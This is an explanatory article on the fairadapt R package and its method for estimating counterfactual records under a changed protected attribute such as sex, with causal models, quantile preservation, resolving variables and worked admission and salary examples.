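# Estimating individual counterfactual outcomes under a changed protected attribute with fairadapt

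## What is an individual counterfactual under a changed protected attribute?

fairadapt is a statistical method, and a package for the programming language R, that estimates how a person's record would have looked if that person had belonged to a different group. Drago Plečko, Nicolai Meinshausen and Nicolas Bennett developed it at ETH Zürich. The groups come from a protected attribute: a characteristic, such as sex or race, whose influence an analyst wants to remove from the data before training a model on them.

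Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024), in *fairadapt*, the paper that documents the software, put the question from the individual's side: "What would my salary have been, had I been of a different gender/race?" One of their examples uses 2018 survey data on US government employees. The first man in the file was 64 and earned about $43,000 a year. fairadapt's estimate of his salary, had he been a woman, is about $36,200. (The paper prints logarithms; these are the same figures in dollars.)

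Nothing in the file can confirm the second number, because the file holds only the salary this man earned as a man. A woman of 64 in the same occupation is a different person with her own history, and collecting more data only adds more people who each appear under one sex. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can observe both a female and a male version of the same individual. The problem is not limited to sex and race, since a randomised drug trial also shows each patient either with the drug or without it, never both. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows more generally that data from one level of causal knowledge (observation, experiment, counterfactual) almost always leave questions at the higher levels underdetermined.

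So any answer has to combine the data with assumptions about how the data were generated. A structural causal model is the standard way to write down such assumptions.

### A causal model of university admission

Plečko and Meinshausen (2020), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, illustrate their method with university applicants. $A$ is the applicant's sex, with $A = 0$ for women, the baseline group, and $A = 1$ for men, whose data the method changes. $E$ is earlier educational achievement, such as school grades. $T$ is the admission test result, and $Y$ is the final score on which the university bases its decision.

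A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here sex has arrows to grades, test and final score; grades have arrows to test and final score; the test has an arrow to the final score. The parents of a variable are its direct causes, so the parents of $T$ are $A$ and $E$. The descendants of $A$ are all the variables one can reach from it by following arrows, which in this example means everything else. Grades and test score are also mediators, since sex affects them and they in turn affect the outcome. (The sample code in the software paper omits the direct arrow from sex to final score. In that version sex matters only through the mediators.)

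Variables that do not descend from $A$ stay as they are when $A$ changes. In the salary example, the man's age remains 64 in his female version because the graph has no arrow from sex to age.

The graph leaves open how strong each influence is and what form it takes. A structural causal model fills this in with one equation per variable:

$$E = f_E(A, U_E), \qquad T = f_T(A, E, U_T), \qquad Y = f_Y(A, E, T, U_Y).$$

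Each $U$ is an unobserved noise term. $U_E$, for example, stands for whatever makes two applicants of the same sex get different grades, such as diligence, teachers, or luck on the day. Given a person's sex and the values of the three noise terms, the equations determine the whole record. In the basic version of the model, the noise terms are independent of one another, meaning that no hidden common cause links the variables.

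In such a model, the operation $do(A = 0)$ replaces the mechanism that normally sets $A$ with the constant 0 and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from selecting the records with $A = 0$. Selection picks out the existing women, with whatever noise terms they have, while the do-operation turns everyone into a woman and recomputes the variables downstream of $A$. The two give the same distribution of outcomes when $A$ has no causes in the model, observed or hidden. A later section takes up the separate dispute over whether "setting" a person's sex or race describes anything sensible in the world.

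### Three steps to one person's counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same person if $A$ had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's recipe for computing one. It has three steps, abduction, action and prediction, and a numerical example shows what each does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the admission model is

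$$E = 60 + 10A + U_E, \qquad T = 20 + 5A + 0.5E + U_T, \qquad Y = 2A + 0.5E + 0.5T + U_Y,$$

and that a male applicant has grades of 78, a test score of 70 and a final score of 77.

1. **Abduction**: infer his noise terms from what he achieved. The model gives men grades of 70 plus noise, so $U_E = 8$. A man with grades of 78 gets a test score of 64 plus noise, so $U_T = 6$. The same subtraction for the final score gives $U_Y = 1$.
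2. **Action**: set $A = 0$.
3. **Prediction**: recompute the descendants of $A$ in causal order, with his own noise terms. His grades become $60 + 8 = 68$. His test score, which now depends on the lower grades, becomes $20 + 34 + 6 = 60$. His final score becomes $34 + 30 + 1 = 65$.

If the model is right, he would have scored 65 instead of 77 had he been a woman. The counterfactual keeps his noise terms the same, which is the only reason the result describes him and not an average woman, who in this model has grades of 60.

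The first step, abduction, could recover each noise term exactly by subtraction because each equation adds its noise term. With a yes-or-no outcome such as "admitted", many noise values fit the same observation. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over noise terms, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

An analyst with real data doesn't know the equations, so fairadapt estimates them. It treats a person's rank among people with the same parent values as the noise term to carry over to the counterfactual.

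### Why changing A alone answers a different question

One shortcut is to change "male" to "female" in the man's record and leave the rest as it was. In the invented model, this gives a final score of $39 + 35 + 1 = 75$.

| | Sex $A$ | Grades $E$ | Test $T$ | Final score $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 78 | 70 | 77 |
| $A$ changed, descendants recomputed | 0 | 68 | 60 | 65 |
| $A$ changed, grades and test kept | 0 | 78 | 70 | 75 |

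The shortcut gives a difference of 2 points, while the full counterfactual gives 12. The 2 points measure the effect of sex on the final score when grades and test result are held fixed, as when an assessor reads the same file under a woman's name. Causal analysts call this a direct effect. It requires a nested counterfactual, which *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines as the outcome under one value of $A$ with the mediators at the values they would take under the other. The other 10 points are the effect of sex on the score through the grades and the test. An analyst who thinks that unequal treatment at school lowers women's grades will want to include those points. One who regards the test as a legitimate measure may want to leave out part of them, which fairadapt allows through "resolving variables".

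Finding a real woman with the same grades and test score does not give the man's counterfactual either. In the invented model, a woman with grades of 78 has $U_E = 18$, against the man's 8, and her test score of 70 implies $U_T = 11$, against his 6. Her results match his because she did much better relative to other women than he did relative to other men. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a one-line model, $X = A + U$. Two people with equal $X$ and different $A$ must have different $U$, so comparing them compares different individuals rather than the same individual under two values of $A$.

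### Group gap, average effect and individual counterfactual

Three quantities are easy to run together here, and evidence about one of them can say very little about another.

The **difference between groups**, $E[Y \mid A = 1] - E[Y \mid A = 0]$, is the men's average outcome minus the women's. It requires no causal model. Researchers also call it the total variation.

The **average effect of $A$** is $E[Y_{A \leftarrow 1}] - E[Y_{A \leftarrow 0}]$, where the subscript shows the value to which the do-operation sets $A$. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits the group difference into this total effect and a spurious remainder. If the men in a workforce happen to be older than the women, and older employees earn more, part of the salary gap reflects age and would persist even if sex had no effect on pay. The total effect divides further into a direct effect of $A$ on the outcome and an effect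 through the mediators.

The **individual counterfactual** is $Y_{A \leftarrow 0}(u)$, the outcome for the one person whose noise terms are $u$. In the invented admission model, the effect of sex is exactly 12 points for everybody, so all three targets equal 12 if the noise terms are also independent of sex. Real effects can vary between people. Kusner and colleagues point out that the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half the population and equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half.

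The software paper's output shows that individual estimates can differ substantially from the average gap between groups. In its synthetic admission data, women's final scores are on average 0.70 lower than men's. For the first man in the file, fairadapt changes the score from 1.95 to 0.43, a drop of about 1.5. Another man's score goes from 0.63 to 0.19, a drop of 0.44. Both drops are estimates, and readers cannot use the average gap to check whether either is correct.

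*Fair Enough?* (2023), a survey of the limits of fairness requirements, describes the recurring difficulty with this approach. Individual-level measures can reveal effects that averaging hides, but the more fine-grained the measure, the more likely it is that observational data cannot determine the answer without further modelling assumptions.

### The fairness criteria behind the method

fairadapt's authors wanted counterfactuals for a purpose, which was to train predictors that satisfy certain definitions of fairness. Two definitions matter most, and both concern the prediction $\hat{Y}$ that a model makes, as distinct from the outcome $Y$ itself.

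**Demographic parity** requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that $P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$. It is a property of groups, and anyone who has the predictions and group labels can check it.

**Counterfactual fairness**, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, requires the prediction for a person to have the same distribution in the actual world as in the world where that person's $A$ had been different:

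$$P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow 0} = y) = P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow 1} = y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Here $P_{x,a}$ is the probability given the person's actual attribute $a$ and the values $x$ of their other observed features $X$. Both sides condition on these same values and differ only in the hypothetical value of $A$.

Simply withholding $A$ from the model does not achieve this. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, and where members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A premium based on car colour alone overcharges that group. The remedy looks odd at first: the insurer should give the model race as well. With a linear model $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ for the preference for red and $Y = \gamma U$ for accidents, a regression of $Y$ on both $X$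 and $A$ yields

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}(X - \alpha A) = \gamma U,$$

which depends on aggressiveness only. The model has to see race in order to subtract its influence on car colour. The trick is not general, though. If car colour itself affected accidents, the same regression would no longer be counterfactually fair.

There is some dispute about how counterfactual fairness relates to demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor built on noise terms satisfies demographic parity if $A$ and $X$ determine those terms exactly and any other inputs are independent of $A$ given those terms. If the noise terms remain uncertain, parity need not follow. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) cites a paper whose title states that counterfactual fairness "is basically" demographic parity. Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual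 fairness. For example, if a noise term $U$ is symmetric around zero and a predictor gives women the score $U$ and men the score $-U$, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds. Yet almost every man would have received a different score as a woman.

fairadapt aims at both criteria by replacing each record with a "fair twin", the adapted version of the person with $A$ at the baseline. If the twin is the true counterfactual, a model that sees only twins gives the person the same prediction whatever their sex. If it is not, Plečko and Meinshausen show that a weaker guarantee survives. With no resolving variables, predictions from the adapted data still satisfy demographic parity, provided the causal graph is right and leaving estimation error aside. A successful parity check is therefore no evidence that any single twin is accurate.

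### From preprint to version 1.0.0

Plečko and Meinshausen posted the method as a preprint in November 2019, when the R package was already available on CRAN, the central archive for R software. Their example was a loan application with education and salary as mediators and men as the baseline, so the question was "What would my attributes look like, had I been male?" The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the revised paper in November 2020, with the admission example and women as the baseline. The user chooses the baseline, which determines whose records change.

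Bennett joined for the software paper, which the *Journal of Statistical Software* published in August 2024. The 2020 method required independent noise terms and a protected attribute with no causes in the graph, but the later package relaxes both conditions in certain cases. It also offers several ways to estimate the equations, checks on how well they fit, and repeated resampling of the data to show how much the results vary.

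Plecko and Bennett (2024) released version 1.0.0 of *fairadapt* on CRAN on 6 September 2024. The version number marks the publication of the article more than any change to the method, since the changelog, *fairadapt 1.0.0*, lists only updates to the accompanying tutorial. No later version has followed, and the developer's page for *fairadapt* on the package-hosting site R-universe still listed 1.0.0 in October 2026.

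## How does fairadapt compute one person's counterfactual?

fairadapt goes through the same abduction, action and prediction as before, with ranks in place of known noise terms. From a file of records and a causal graph, it estimates how each variable is distributed among people with given values of its parents, and where in that distribution a particular person stands.

That standing is the person's latent quantile, their rank from 0 to 1 on a variable among people with the same values of its parents. A man whose latent quantile for grades is 0.84 has better grades than 84% of men. fairadapt assumes that his latent quantiles would have been the same if he had been a woman (the quantile preservation assumption, covered in a later section), so it uses the grades of a woman whose latent quantile is 0.84 as his counterfactual grades.

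Plečko and Meinshausen show in an appendix that a change of variables lets a rank stand in for a noise term. Among people with the same values for the parents of a continuous variable $V$, the cumulative distribution function $F(v)$ is the share at or below $v$. Then $U = F(V)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $V = F^{-1}(U)$. Any structural equation for a continuous variable can therefore be rewritten with the person's rank as the noise term, and it will generate the same data. That a person keeps the same $U$ when $A$ changes does not follow from this and must be assumed separately.

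### The algorithm for continuous variables

The software paper by Plečko and colleagues gives the algorithm in a few lines:

1. Set $A$ to the baseline for everyone.
2. Put the descendants of $A$ in causal order, so that every variable comes after its parents.
3. Take the descendants one at a time. For each one, estimate its distribution given its parents, read off the person's latent quantile at their actual parent values, and find the value at that same quantile in the baseline distribution, using the parent values already adapted in earlier rounds.

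Write $\tilde v$ for the adapted value of a variable and $\widetilde{pa}$ for the adapted values of its parents, including $A = 0$ where $A$ is a parent. Each round then computes

$$\tilde v = F^{-1}_{V \mid \widetilde{pa}}\big(F_{V \mid pa}(v)\big).$$

The inner function turns the person's value into a rank, and the outer function turns that rank back into a value. Some graphs allow more than one causal order, but Plečko and Meinshausen note that the result is the same for every order. Discrete variables such as "admitted" need an extra random step because many people share the same value and so have no unique rank.

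Adaptation does not change records already in the baseline group, so adapting a fair twin again has no effect. Variables that do not descend from $A$ still count as parents, so in the salary example, the 64-year-old man's twin gets her salary from the estimated distribution for 64-year-old women with her adapted education and occupation.

For the admission example there are three rounds. A man with grades $e$, test score $t$ and final score $y$ gets adapted values $\tilde e$, $\tilde t$ and $\tilde y$ that satisfy

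$$P(E \ge e \mid A = 1) = P(E \ge \tilde e \mid A = 0),$$

$$P(T \ge t \mid E = e, A = 1) = P(T \ge \tilde t \mid E = \tilde e, A = 0),$$

$$P(Y \ge y \mid E = e, T = t, A = 1) = P(Y \ge \tilde y \mid E = \tilde e, T = \tilde t, A = 0).$$

The left side of each line describes men like him and the right side describes women like his twin.

The 2020 journal article gives a different second line, with no $A$ on either side. This looks like a mistake, because the general algorithm in the same article conditions on all parents, and sex is a parent of the test score. The corresponding formula in Plečko and Meinshausen's 2019 preprint also includes $A$. Omitting $A$ would change the answer, as the example below shows.

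### A worked example

Suppose (the numbers are again invented, on a standardised scale) that the true model is

$$E = 2A + \varepsilon_1, \qquad T = 0.5E + A + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = E + T + A + \varepsilon_3,$$

where the three noise terms are independent and standard normal. A man has grades of 3, a test score of 4 and a final score of 10. Below, $N(m, 1)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1.

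| Variable | His value | Men with his parent values | His rank | Women with the adapted parent values | Adapted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades $E$ | 3 | $N(2, 1)$ | 0.841 | $N(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Test $T$ | 4 | $N(2.5, 1)$ | 0.933 | $N(0.5, 1)$ | 2 |
| Final score $Y$ | 10 | $N(8, 1)$ | 0.977 | $N(3, 1)$ | 5 |

**Grades.** Men's grades have mean 2, so his noise term is 1, which is the 84th percentile. Women's grades have mean 0, and their 84th percentile is 1.

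**Test.** Men with grades of 3 have an average test score of $0.5 \times 3 + 1 = 2.5$. His score is 1.5 above that, at the 93rd percentile. Women with grades of 1, the value from the previous round, have an average of 0.5 and a 93rd percentile of 2, so his counterfactual test score is 2.

**Final score.** Men with his grades and test score average $3 + 4 + 1 = 8$, so his noise term is 2 and his rank is 0.977. Women with grades of 1 and a test score of 2 average 3, and the same rank among them gives a final score of 5.

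His fair twin therefore has grades of 1, a test score of 2 and a final score of 5.

In the second round, the formula without $A$ would rank him among everybody with grades of 3, nearly all of them men, and then take the test score at the same rank among everybody with grades of 1. If the file has equal numbers of men and women, half of that second group are men, whose test scores are a point higher than the women's. His adapted test score would be about 2.7 instead of 2 and would still include part of the direct effect of sex on the test.

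Using adapted parents matters just as much. If the last round were based on women with his actual grades and test score, 3 and 4, the answer would be $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$, which is the result of changing only $A$ in his record. That answer would also be hard to estimate, since only about one woman in 740 has grades of 3 or more in this model. Adapted parents avoid this problem because the men's adapted grades have the same distribution as the women's actual grades, so the baseline estimates apply to values that many women have.

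In this model every man loses 5 points, and subtracting group averages would have given the same twin. Matching ranks gives a different result when the distributions differ in shape. If women's grades still had mean 0 but a standard deviation of 2, our man at the 84th percentile would get adapted grades of 2 and lose one point. A man with grades of 1, at the 16th percentile of men, would get −2 and lose three. The gap in average grades would still be 2, so subtracting averages would take 2 points from both men.

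### Where the fall of five points comes from

The final score drops from 10 to 5. Because the model is linear, one can split the drop exactly, by multiplying the coefficients along each route from sex to the final score:

| Route | Calculation | Fall in $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A \to Y$ | $1$ | 1 |
| $A \to E \to Y$ | $2 \times 1$ | 2 |
| $A \to E \to T \to Y$ | $2 \times 0.5 \times 1$ | 1 |
| $A \to T \to Y$ | $1 \times 1$ | 1 |

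One point of the difference is the direct effect of sex on the outcome. Three points come from the effect of sex on grades. The twin's grades are two points lower, which lowers the outcome by two points directly and by one more through the test. The last point comes from the direct effect of sex on the test, which is the difference in test scores between men and women with the same grades.

fairadapt does not produce this table. It returns the twin's values, with all the routes removed together, and an analyst who wants to keep one of them has to tell the package so in advance. Nor do the parts always add up so neatly. If the final score gave the test more weight for men than for women, the size of each part would depend on the order in which one removed them. The twin itself would still be well defined.

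### Estimating the distributions

In the worked example, the distributions came from the equations. A real dataset may contain nobody else with a man's exact grades and test score, so his rank among "men like him" can't be found by counting. fairadapt uses quantile regression instead. For given parent values, this estimates the value of a variable below which a chosen share $\tau$ of people fall, rather than the average that ordinary regression estimates. An example is the 90th percentile of test scores among men with grades of 3. Repeating this for many values of $\tau$ traces out the whole distribution.

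When $A$ has no causes in the graph, the default method in the code for this step, *Quantile Engine Constructor for the Quantile Learning step*, fits one model to the men and another to the women for each variable. To adapt a man's value, the package uses the men's model to predict a list of quantiles from his values for the variable's parents. His rank is the share of that list at or below his own value. The women's model then predicts a second list from the adapted parent values, and the package gives his twin the entry at his rank, interpolating between neighbours if necessary.

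The lists are finite, so the results are slightly imprecise. With linear quantile regression, the package uses 102 values of $\tau$, from 0.001 to 0.999. In the worked example, even if the quantiles were estimated perfectly, 85 of the 102 would be at or below the man's grades, giving him a rank of 0.833 instead of 0.841 and adapted grades of about 0.98 instead of 1. The error is larger at the extremes. A man whose grades are above every entry in the men's list gets rank 1, and his twin gets the top entry in the women's list, however far above the other men he was. With the default forest, every entry in the women's list is a value that some woman in the data had, so no man's twin can have better grades than the best woman in the data.

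The sample graph in the software paper has no arrow from sex to final score, which implies that men and women with the same grades and test score have the same distribution of final scores. The default method still models the two distributions separately, so if sex does affect the score directly, the adaptation removes that effect even though the analyst left out the arrow.

The package offers three ways of estimating the quantiles.

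**Quantile regression forests**, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006, are the default. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which uses a random sample of the records to sort people into small groups with similar parent values. An ordinary forest averages the outcomes in the groups where a new person lands. A quantile forest keeps the individual outcomes and treats them as a sample from the distribution for similar people. fairadapt grows 500 trees and by default doesn't split groups of fewer than 20 people. To rank someone whose record is in the training data, it uses only the trees that did not train on that record, so that the person's own outcome isn't part of the sample they are ranked against. Forests need no assumption about the shape of the relationship and can handle a mix of numeric and categorical variables. Plečko and Meinshausen warn that forests may do worse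 when the spread of a variable changes with its parents, and say they chose them for their speed.

**Linear quantile regression** fits a separate linear function of the parents for each $\tau$. It is the fastest option and would be exactly right in the worked example, where every quantile is a linear function of the parents. If the true relationship is curved, it gets people's ranks wrong.

**Quantile neural networks** can also fit curves. The version in fairadapt estimates all the quantiles together and prevents them from crossing, so the estimated 60th percentile can never lie below the 50th. Quantiles from linear regressions fitted separately for each $\tau$ can cross. fairadapt fits one network to both groups and includes sex as an input only where the graph makes sex a parent, so the missing arrow would do harm here. Plečko and colleagues consider the network competitive for small samples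 but too slow for large ones.

They published these runtimes for the synthetic admission data, on a laptop-class Intel processor:

| Estimator | 200 training and 200 test records | 500 training and 500 test records |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | 0.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Linear quantile regression | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Quantile neural network | 37.7 s | 96.8 s |

The published table omits the unit, but the *Replication script for "fairadapt"* shows that each figure is the average of five runs, in seconds. The network takes roughly a hundred times as long as the forest on a file with only three variables to adapt. Runtime doesn't measure accuracy, and a later section covers the simulations that compare the estimators.

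### Checking the fit with the quantile loss

All three estimators have settings that an analyst can tune, and tuning needs a score. fairadapt uses the quantile loss. For an observed value $x$ and a predicted $\tau$-quantile $q$,

$$\rho_\tau(x, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(x - q) & \text{if } x \ge q,\\ (1 - \tau)(q - x) & \text{if } x < q. \end{cases}$$

When $\tau = 0.75$, the loss is 0.75 if the observed value is one point above the prediction and 0.25 if it is one point below. Raising the prediction a little therefore reduces the loss by 0.75 per point for each person above it and increases the loss by 0.25 per point for each person below it. These changes balance when three people are below the prediction for every one above, so the prediction with the smallest average loss is the true 75th percentile.

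fairadapt computes this loss by cross-validation. It divides the records into a number of parts chosen by the user, fits the model on all but one, and measures the loss on the part it left out, taking each part in turn. It does so for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and reports the average of the three for each variable. With three parts, the synthetic admission data give 0.34 for grades, 0.28 for the test and 0.35 for the final score. Plečko and colleagues suggest trying a grid of settings, such as the depth of the trees or the size of the network, and keeping the combination with the lowest average loss across variables.

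A loss value means little by itself. Even with perfect knowledge of the distributions, the loss is positive, because people with the same parent values in the causal graph still differ. For standard normal noise, as in the worked example, the minimum is about 0.34. The loss is also larger for a variable on a larger scale, so a fair comparison is between two fits of the same variable.

Two details in the August 2023 build of the package code by Plečko and colleagues limit the score's usefulness. First, cross-validation fits one model to both groups, even where the adaptation uses separate models for men and women, so the score belongs to a slightly different model from the one that produces the twins. Second, the parts are consecutive blocks of rows, so a file sorted by year or sex, for instance, needs shuffling first. The loss also stops at the 75th percentile, which makes the score a weak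 check on people with ranks as high as those of the man in the example (0.84, 0.93 and 0.98).

A good score means the model describes the distributions in the data well, but the score cannot show that the man would have kept his ranks as a woman.

### People whose outcome is unknown

The man in the example so far already had a final score. Usually, though, the goal is to predict outcomes for new people, whose records have no $Y$. For them, fairadapt adapts only the features. In the package's own example, the adapted test records contain sex, grades and test score, but no final score.

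Suppose a new male applicant has grades of 3 and a test score of 4. The first two rounds run as before and give his twin grades of 1 and a test score of 2. The third round cannot run because he has no final score yet, so his rank on it is unknown. A predictor can at most estimate the average final score for women with those adapted values, which is 3 in the worked model. The first man's twin had a final score of 5, which is 2 higher because it includes the first man's noise term from the last equation. The package could infer that term only from his actual final score of 10. For a new applicant, fairadapt therefore helps produce a fair prediction, not an estimate of his counterfactual outcome.

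The analyst usually fits the quantile models on the training data and later applies the saved models to new people. This also suits an organisation that receives applications one at a time. Alternatively, the analyst can supply the training and new data together. The new people's grades and test scores then help to estimate the distributions of those variables, while the model for the final score still uses only the training records. Plečko and colleagues suggest combining the data when the training file is small and the new file is comparatively large. With this approach, a person's twin depends partly on who else is in the new batch.

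### Two ways to train the predictor

fairadapt itself doesn't predict anything. After the adaptation, the user trains a model of their choice, and Plečko and Meinshausen recommend either of two training sets:

- **The original data**, with the original features, including $A$, and the original outcomes.
- **The adapted data**, with the adapted features and the adapted outcomes (or "labels"). $A$ is 0 for everyone and so carries no information.

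In both cases, the predictions must use the new person's adapted features. In the worked model, a flexible predictor trained on the original data learns $Y \approx E + T + A$. It predicts 3 for the new applicant's twin, who has $A = 0$, $E = 1$ and $T = 2$. A predictor trained on the adapted data learns $Y \approx E + T$, because every record now follows the women's equation, and it also predicts 3. With his unadapted features, the first predictor would give 8, which includes the full effect of sex, and the second would give 7, which includes most of it.

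Training on the original data uses observed outcomes, but the predictor has to separate the effect of sex from the effects of grades and test score, so $A$ must stay among its inputs. Training on the adapted data makes that separation unnecessary, but it treats the men's estimated outcomes as observed ones, so any error in the last round of the adaptation becomes an error in the training labels.

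Plečko and Meinshausen compared the options in two synthetic examples without resolving variables, each with 5,000 training and 5,000 test records and ten repetitions. They varied the share of the baseline group from 10% to 90% and found similar performance throughout. They advise trying both and picking the one with the better balance of accuracy and fairness in cross-validation. Their main experiments use the adapted data.

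A predictor can also be trained on adapted features and original outcomes. Its predictions still satisfy demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, but they no longer describe the baseline world. For example, among records with adapted grades of 1 and an adapted test score of 2, the women's original final scores average 3 and the men's average 8. With equal numbers of women and men, the predictor gives everyone with those adapted features a score of 5.5. Plečko and Meinshausen discuss this combination in an appendix but leave it out of their recommendations, because when there are resolving variables, it can produce a larger gap between the groups than those variables cause.

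## What do mediators and resolving variables change?

An analyst may object to only some of the causal paths behind the man's five-point fall in the worked example. fairadapt therefore lets the analyst exempt variables from the adaptation, and the man's counterfactual score depends on which variables are exempt.

### Resolving variables

An exempt variable is called a resolving variable, or resolver, a term Plečko and Meinshausen take from a 2017 paper by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues. A resolver must be a descendant of $A$ in the causal graph, and the analyst must consider the effect of $A$ on it non-discriminatory. The analyst can check the first condition in the graph, but the second is a value judgement.

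The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley. Women there often applied to departments with low admission rates, so they had a lower chance of admission overall. If applicants choose their department freely, department is a resolving variable, and the adaptation should leave alone the part of the gap that comes from it. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects would not accept department as a resolving variable.

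The same variable can be a resolver in one application and not in another. Plečko and Meinshausen give the example of physical strength. An employer hiring for a physical job might treat strength as resolving, while the organisers of an athletics training programme might not want men to gain an advantage from it. In the salary data on government employees, Plečko and colleagues mention weekly working hours as a possible resolver, but leave the decision to social scientists who know the context.

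### One man, four counterfactuals

The algorithm needs only a small change: it skips the resolvers. A resolver $R$ keeps its observed value $r$, and any variable that has $R$ as a parent uses that value in its own round. For the outcome, the target is now

$$Y_{A \leftarrow 0,\; R \leftarrow r}(u),$$

where $u$ again stands for the person's noise terms. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one behind the direct effect, except that only the resolvers keep their observed values.

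The man in the worked example had grades of 3, a test score of 4 and a final score of 10. The choice of resolvers gives him four different twins:

| Resolving variables | Grades $E$ | Test $T$ | Final score $Y$ | Fall in $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Test | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Grades | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Grades and test | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

If the test is resolving, fairadapt lowers his grades to 1 as before but leaves his test score at 4. Women with those values have an average final score of 5, and at his rank of 0.977 he scores 2 points more, so he gets 7. If grades are resolving, his test score still changes, because sex also affects the test directly. Women with grades of 3 average 1.5 on the test, and at his rank of 0.933 he gets 3. Women with 3 on both have an average final score of 6, so he gets 8. If both are resolving, fairadapt removes only the direct effect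 of sex on the final score, and the result is the same as changing "male" to "female" in his record.

A resolver preserves the protected attribute's effect along every path that passes through it, including paths that reach it through other variables. Exempting the test therefore preserves the effect of sex that passes through grades and then the test, even if the analyst thinks the difference in grades is unfair.

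All four twins come from the same equations and noise terms, so more data could not help choose among them. Each is the answer to a different question, and the choice depends on a normative view of what counts as discrimination. Depending on that view, the university could correctly tell this man that his score as a woman would have been 5, 7, 8 or 9.

Resolvers can also make estimation harder, because the twin may resemble few real women. When the test is a resolver, the man's twin has grades of 1 and a test score of 4. In this model, only about one in 4,300 women with grades of 1 scores that high on the test. His final score of 7 is exact under the model, but estimating it from real data would rely largely on extrapolation.

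A variable that isn't on the user's list also keeps its value if all its parents are resolvers, because none of its inputs change. This does not apply to a variable with an arrow from $A$.

In the package's synthetic admission data, men's and women's average final scores differ by 0.70. Adaptation reduces this gap to 0.07 with no resolver and to 0.30 with the test score as a resolver. The 0.07 should be zero, so it gives an idea of the estimation error with 500 training records. Most of the 0.30 therefore remains because the user chose to treat the test score as resolving.

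For a linear model, Plečko and Meinshausen prove that fairness with resolvers comes down to one equation. Take a predictor $\hat Y = \alpha_A A + \alpha_E E + \alpha_T T$ in the worked example. Its prediction for a person must not change when $A$ changes and the resolvers stay put, which requires

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_A + 2\alpha_E + 2\alpha_T &= 0 && \text{with no resolver},\\
\alpha_A + 2\alpha_E &= 0 && \text{with the test resolving},\\
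\alpha_A + \alpha_T &= 0 && \text{with grades resolving}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each number is the effect of sex on that feature through paths that don't pass through the resolving variable. If grades and test each have a weight of 1 in the predictor, it has to subtract 4 points from men in the first case, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

As with demographic parity, a group-level version of this requirement does not depend on the quantile preservation assumption. If the causal graph is right, the distribution of predictions is the same under $A = 0$ and $A = 1$ when the resolvers keep their observed values. The claim that the man's own score would have been 7 still depends on quantile preservation.

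### From demographic parity to calibration

A predictor trained on adapted data with no resolvers satisfies demographic parity. As the user adds resolvers, the predictor moves towards calibration, which requires the outcome to be independent of $A$ given the prediction. Among people with a predicted chance of 30%, for example, the same share of men and women should have the outcome. A predictor can satisfy both standards only if the outcome is equally common in the two groups, because two groups with the same distribution of scores and the same outcome rate at every score must have the same overall rate.

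Plečko and Meinshausen prove the link between resolving variables and these two fairness criteria, demographic parity and calibration, for very simple graphs, assuming unlimited data. Suppose $A$ affects a single feature $X$, and $X$ affects the outcome. If $X$ is not resolving, its adapted version is independent of $A$, so any prediction based on it satisfies demographic parity. If $X$ is resolving, the adaptation changes nothing. The best predictor is then the true probability of the outcome given $X$, which is calibrated because $A$ affects the outcome only through $X$.

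In another graph, the arrows run from $A$ to the outcome $Y$ and from $Y$ to $X$. An analyst who accepts the outcomes as fair can treat $Y$ as resolving. A predictor based on $X$ then satisfies a third criterion, equality of odds, which for yes-or-no predictions means that both groups have the same error rates.

In these graphs, $A$ has a path to the outcome through $X$ but no direct arrow to the outcome. The calibration result fails if there is a direct arrow as well. In the worked example, the adaptation removes the one-point direct effect even when grades and test are both resolving variables, so predictions for men are on average one point below their actual scores.

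The two synthetic examples from the comparison of training sets also show what happens between the extremes. In the first, synthetic example A, the groups are equally large and five features are each a quarter of a point lower on average in group 1:

$$X_i = \tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{1}{4}A + \varepsilon_i, \qquad P(Y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(X_1 + \dots + X_5)}},$$

with independent standard normal noise. With the same sample sizes and number of repetitions as before, Plečko and Meinshausen applied fairadapt and fitted a logistic regression. They started with no resolvers and added one feature at a time until all five were resolving. For each set they measured three things:

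- **AUC**, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.
- **The parity gap**, the difference between the groups in the share of people with a predicted probability above one half.
- **A calibration score**, which sorts people into bands by predicted probability and adds up the differences between the groups' actual outcome rates in each band. Lower is better.

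With more resolvers, AUC and the parity gap rose and the calibration score fell. An alternative method that reweights the training records had a higher AUC than fairadapt without resolvers, but did not fully close the parity gap.

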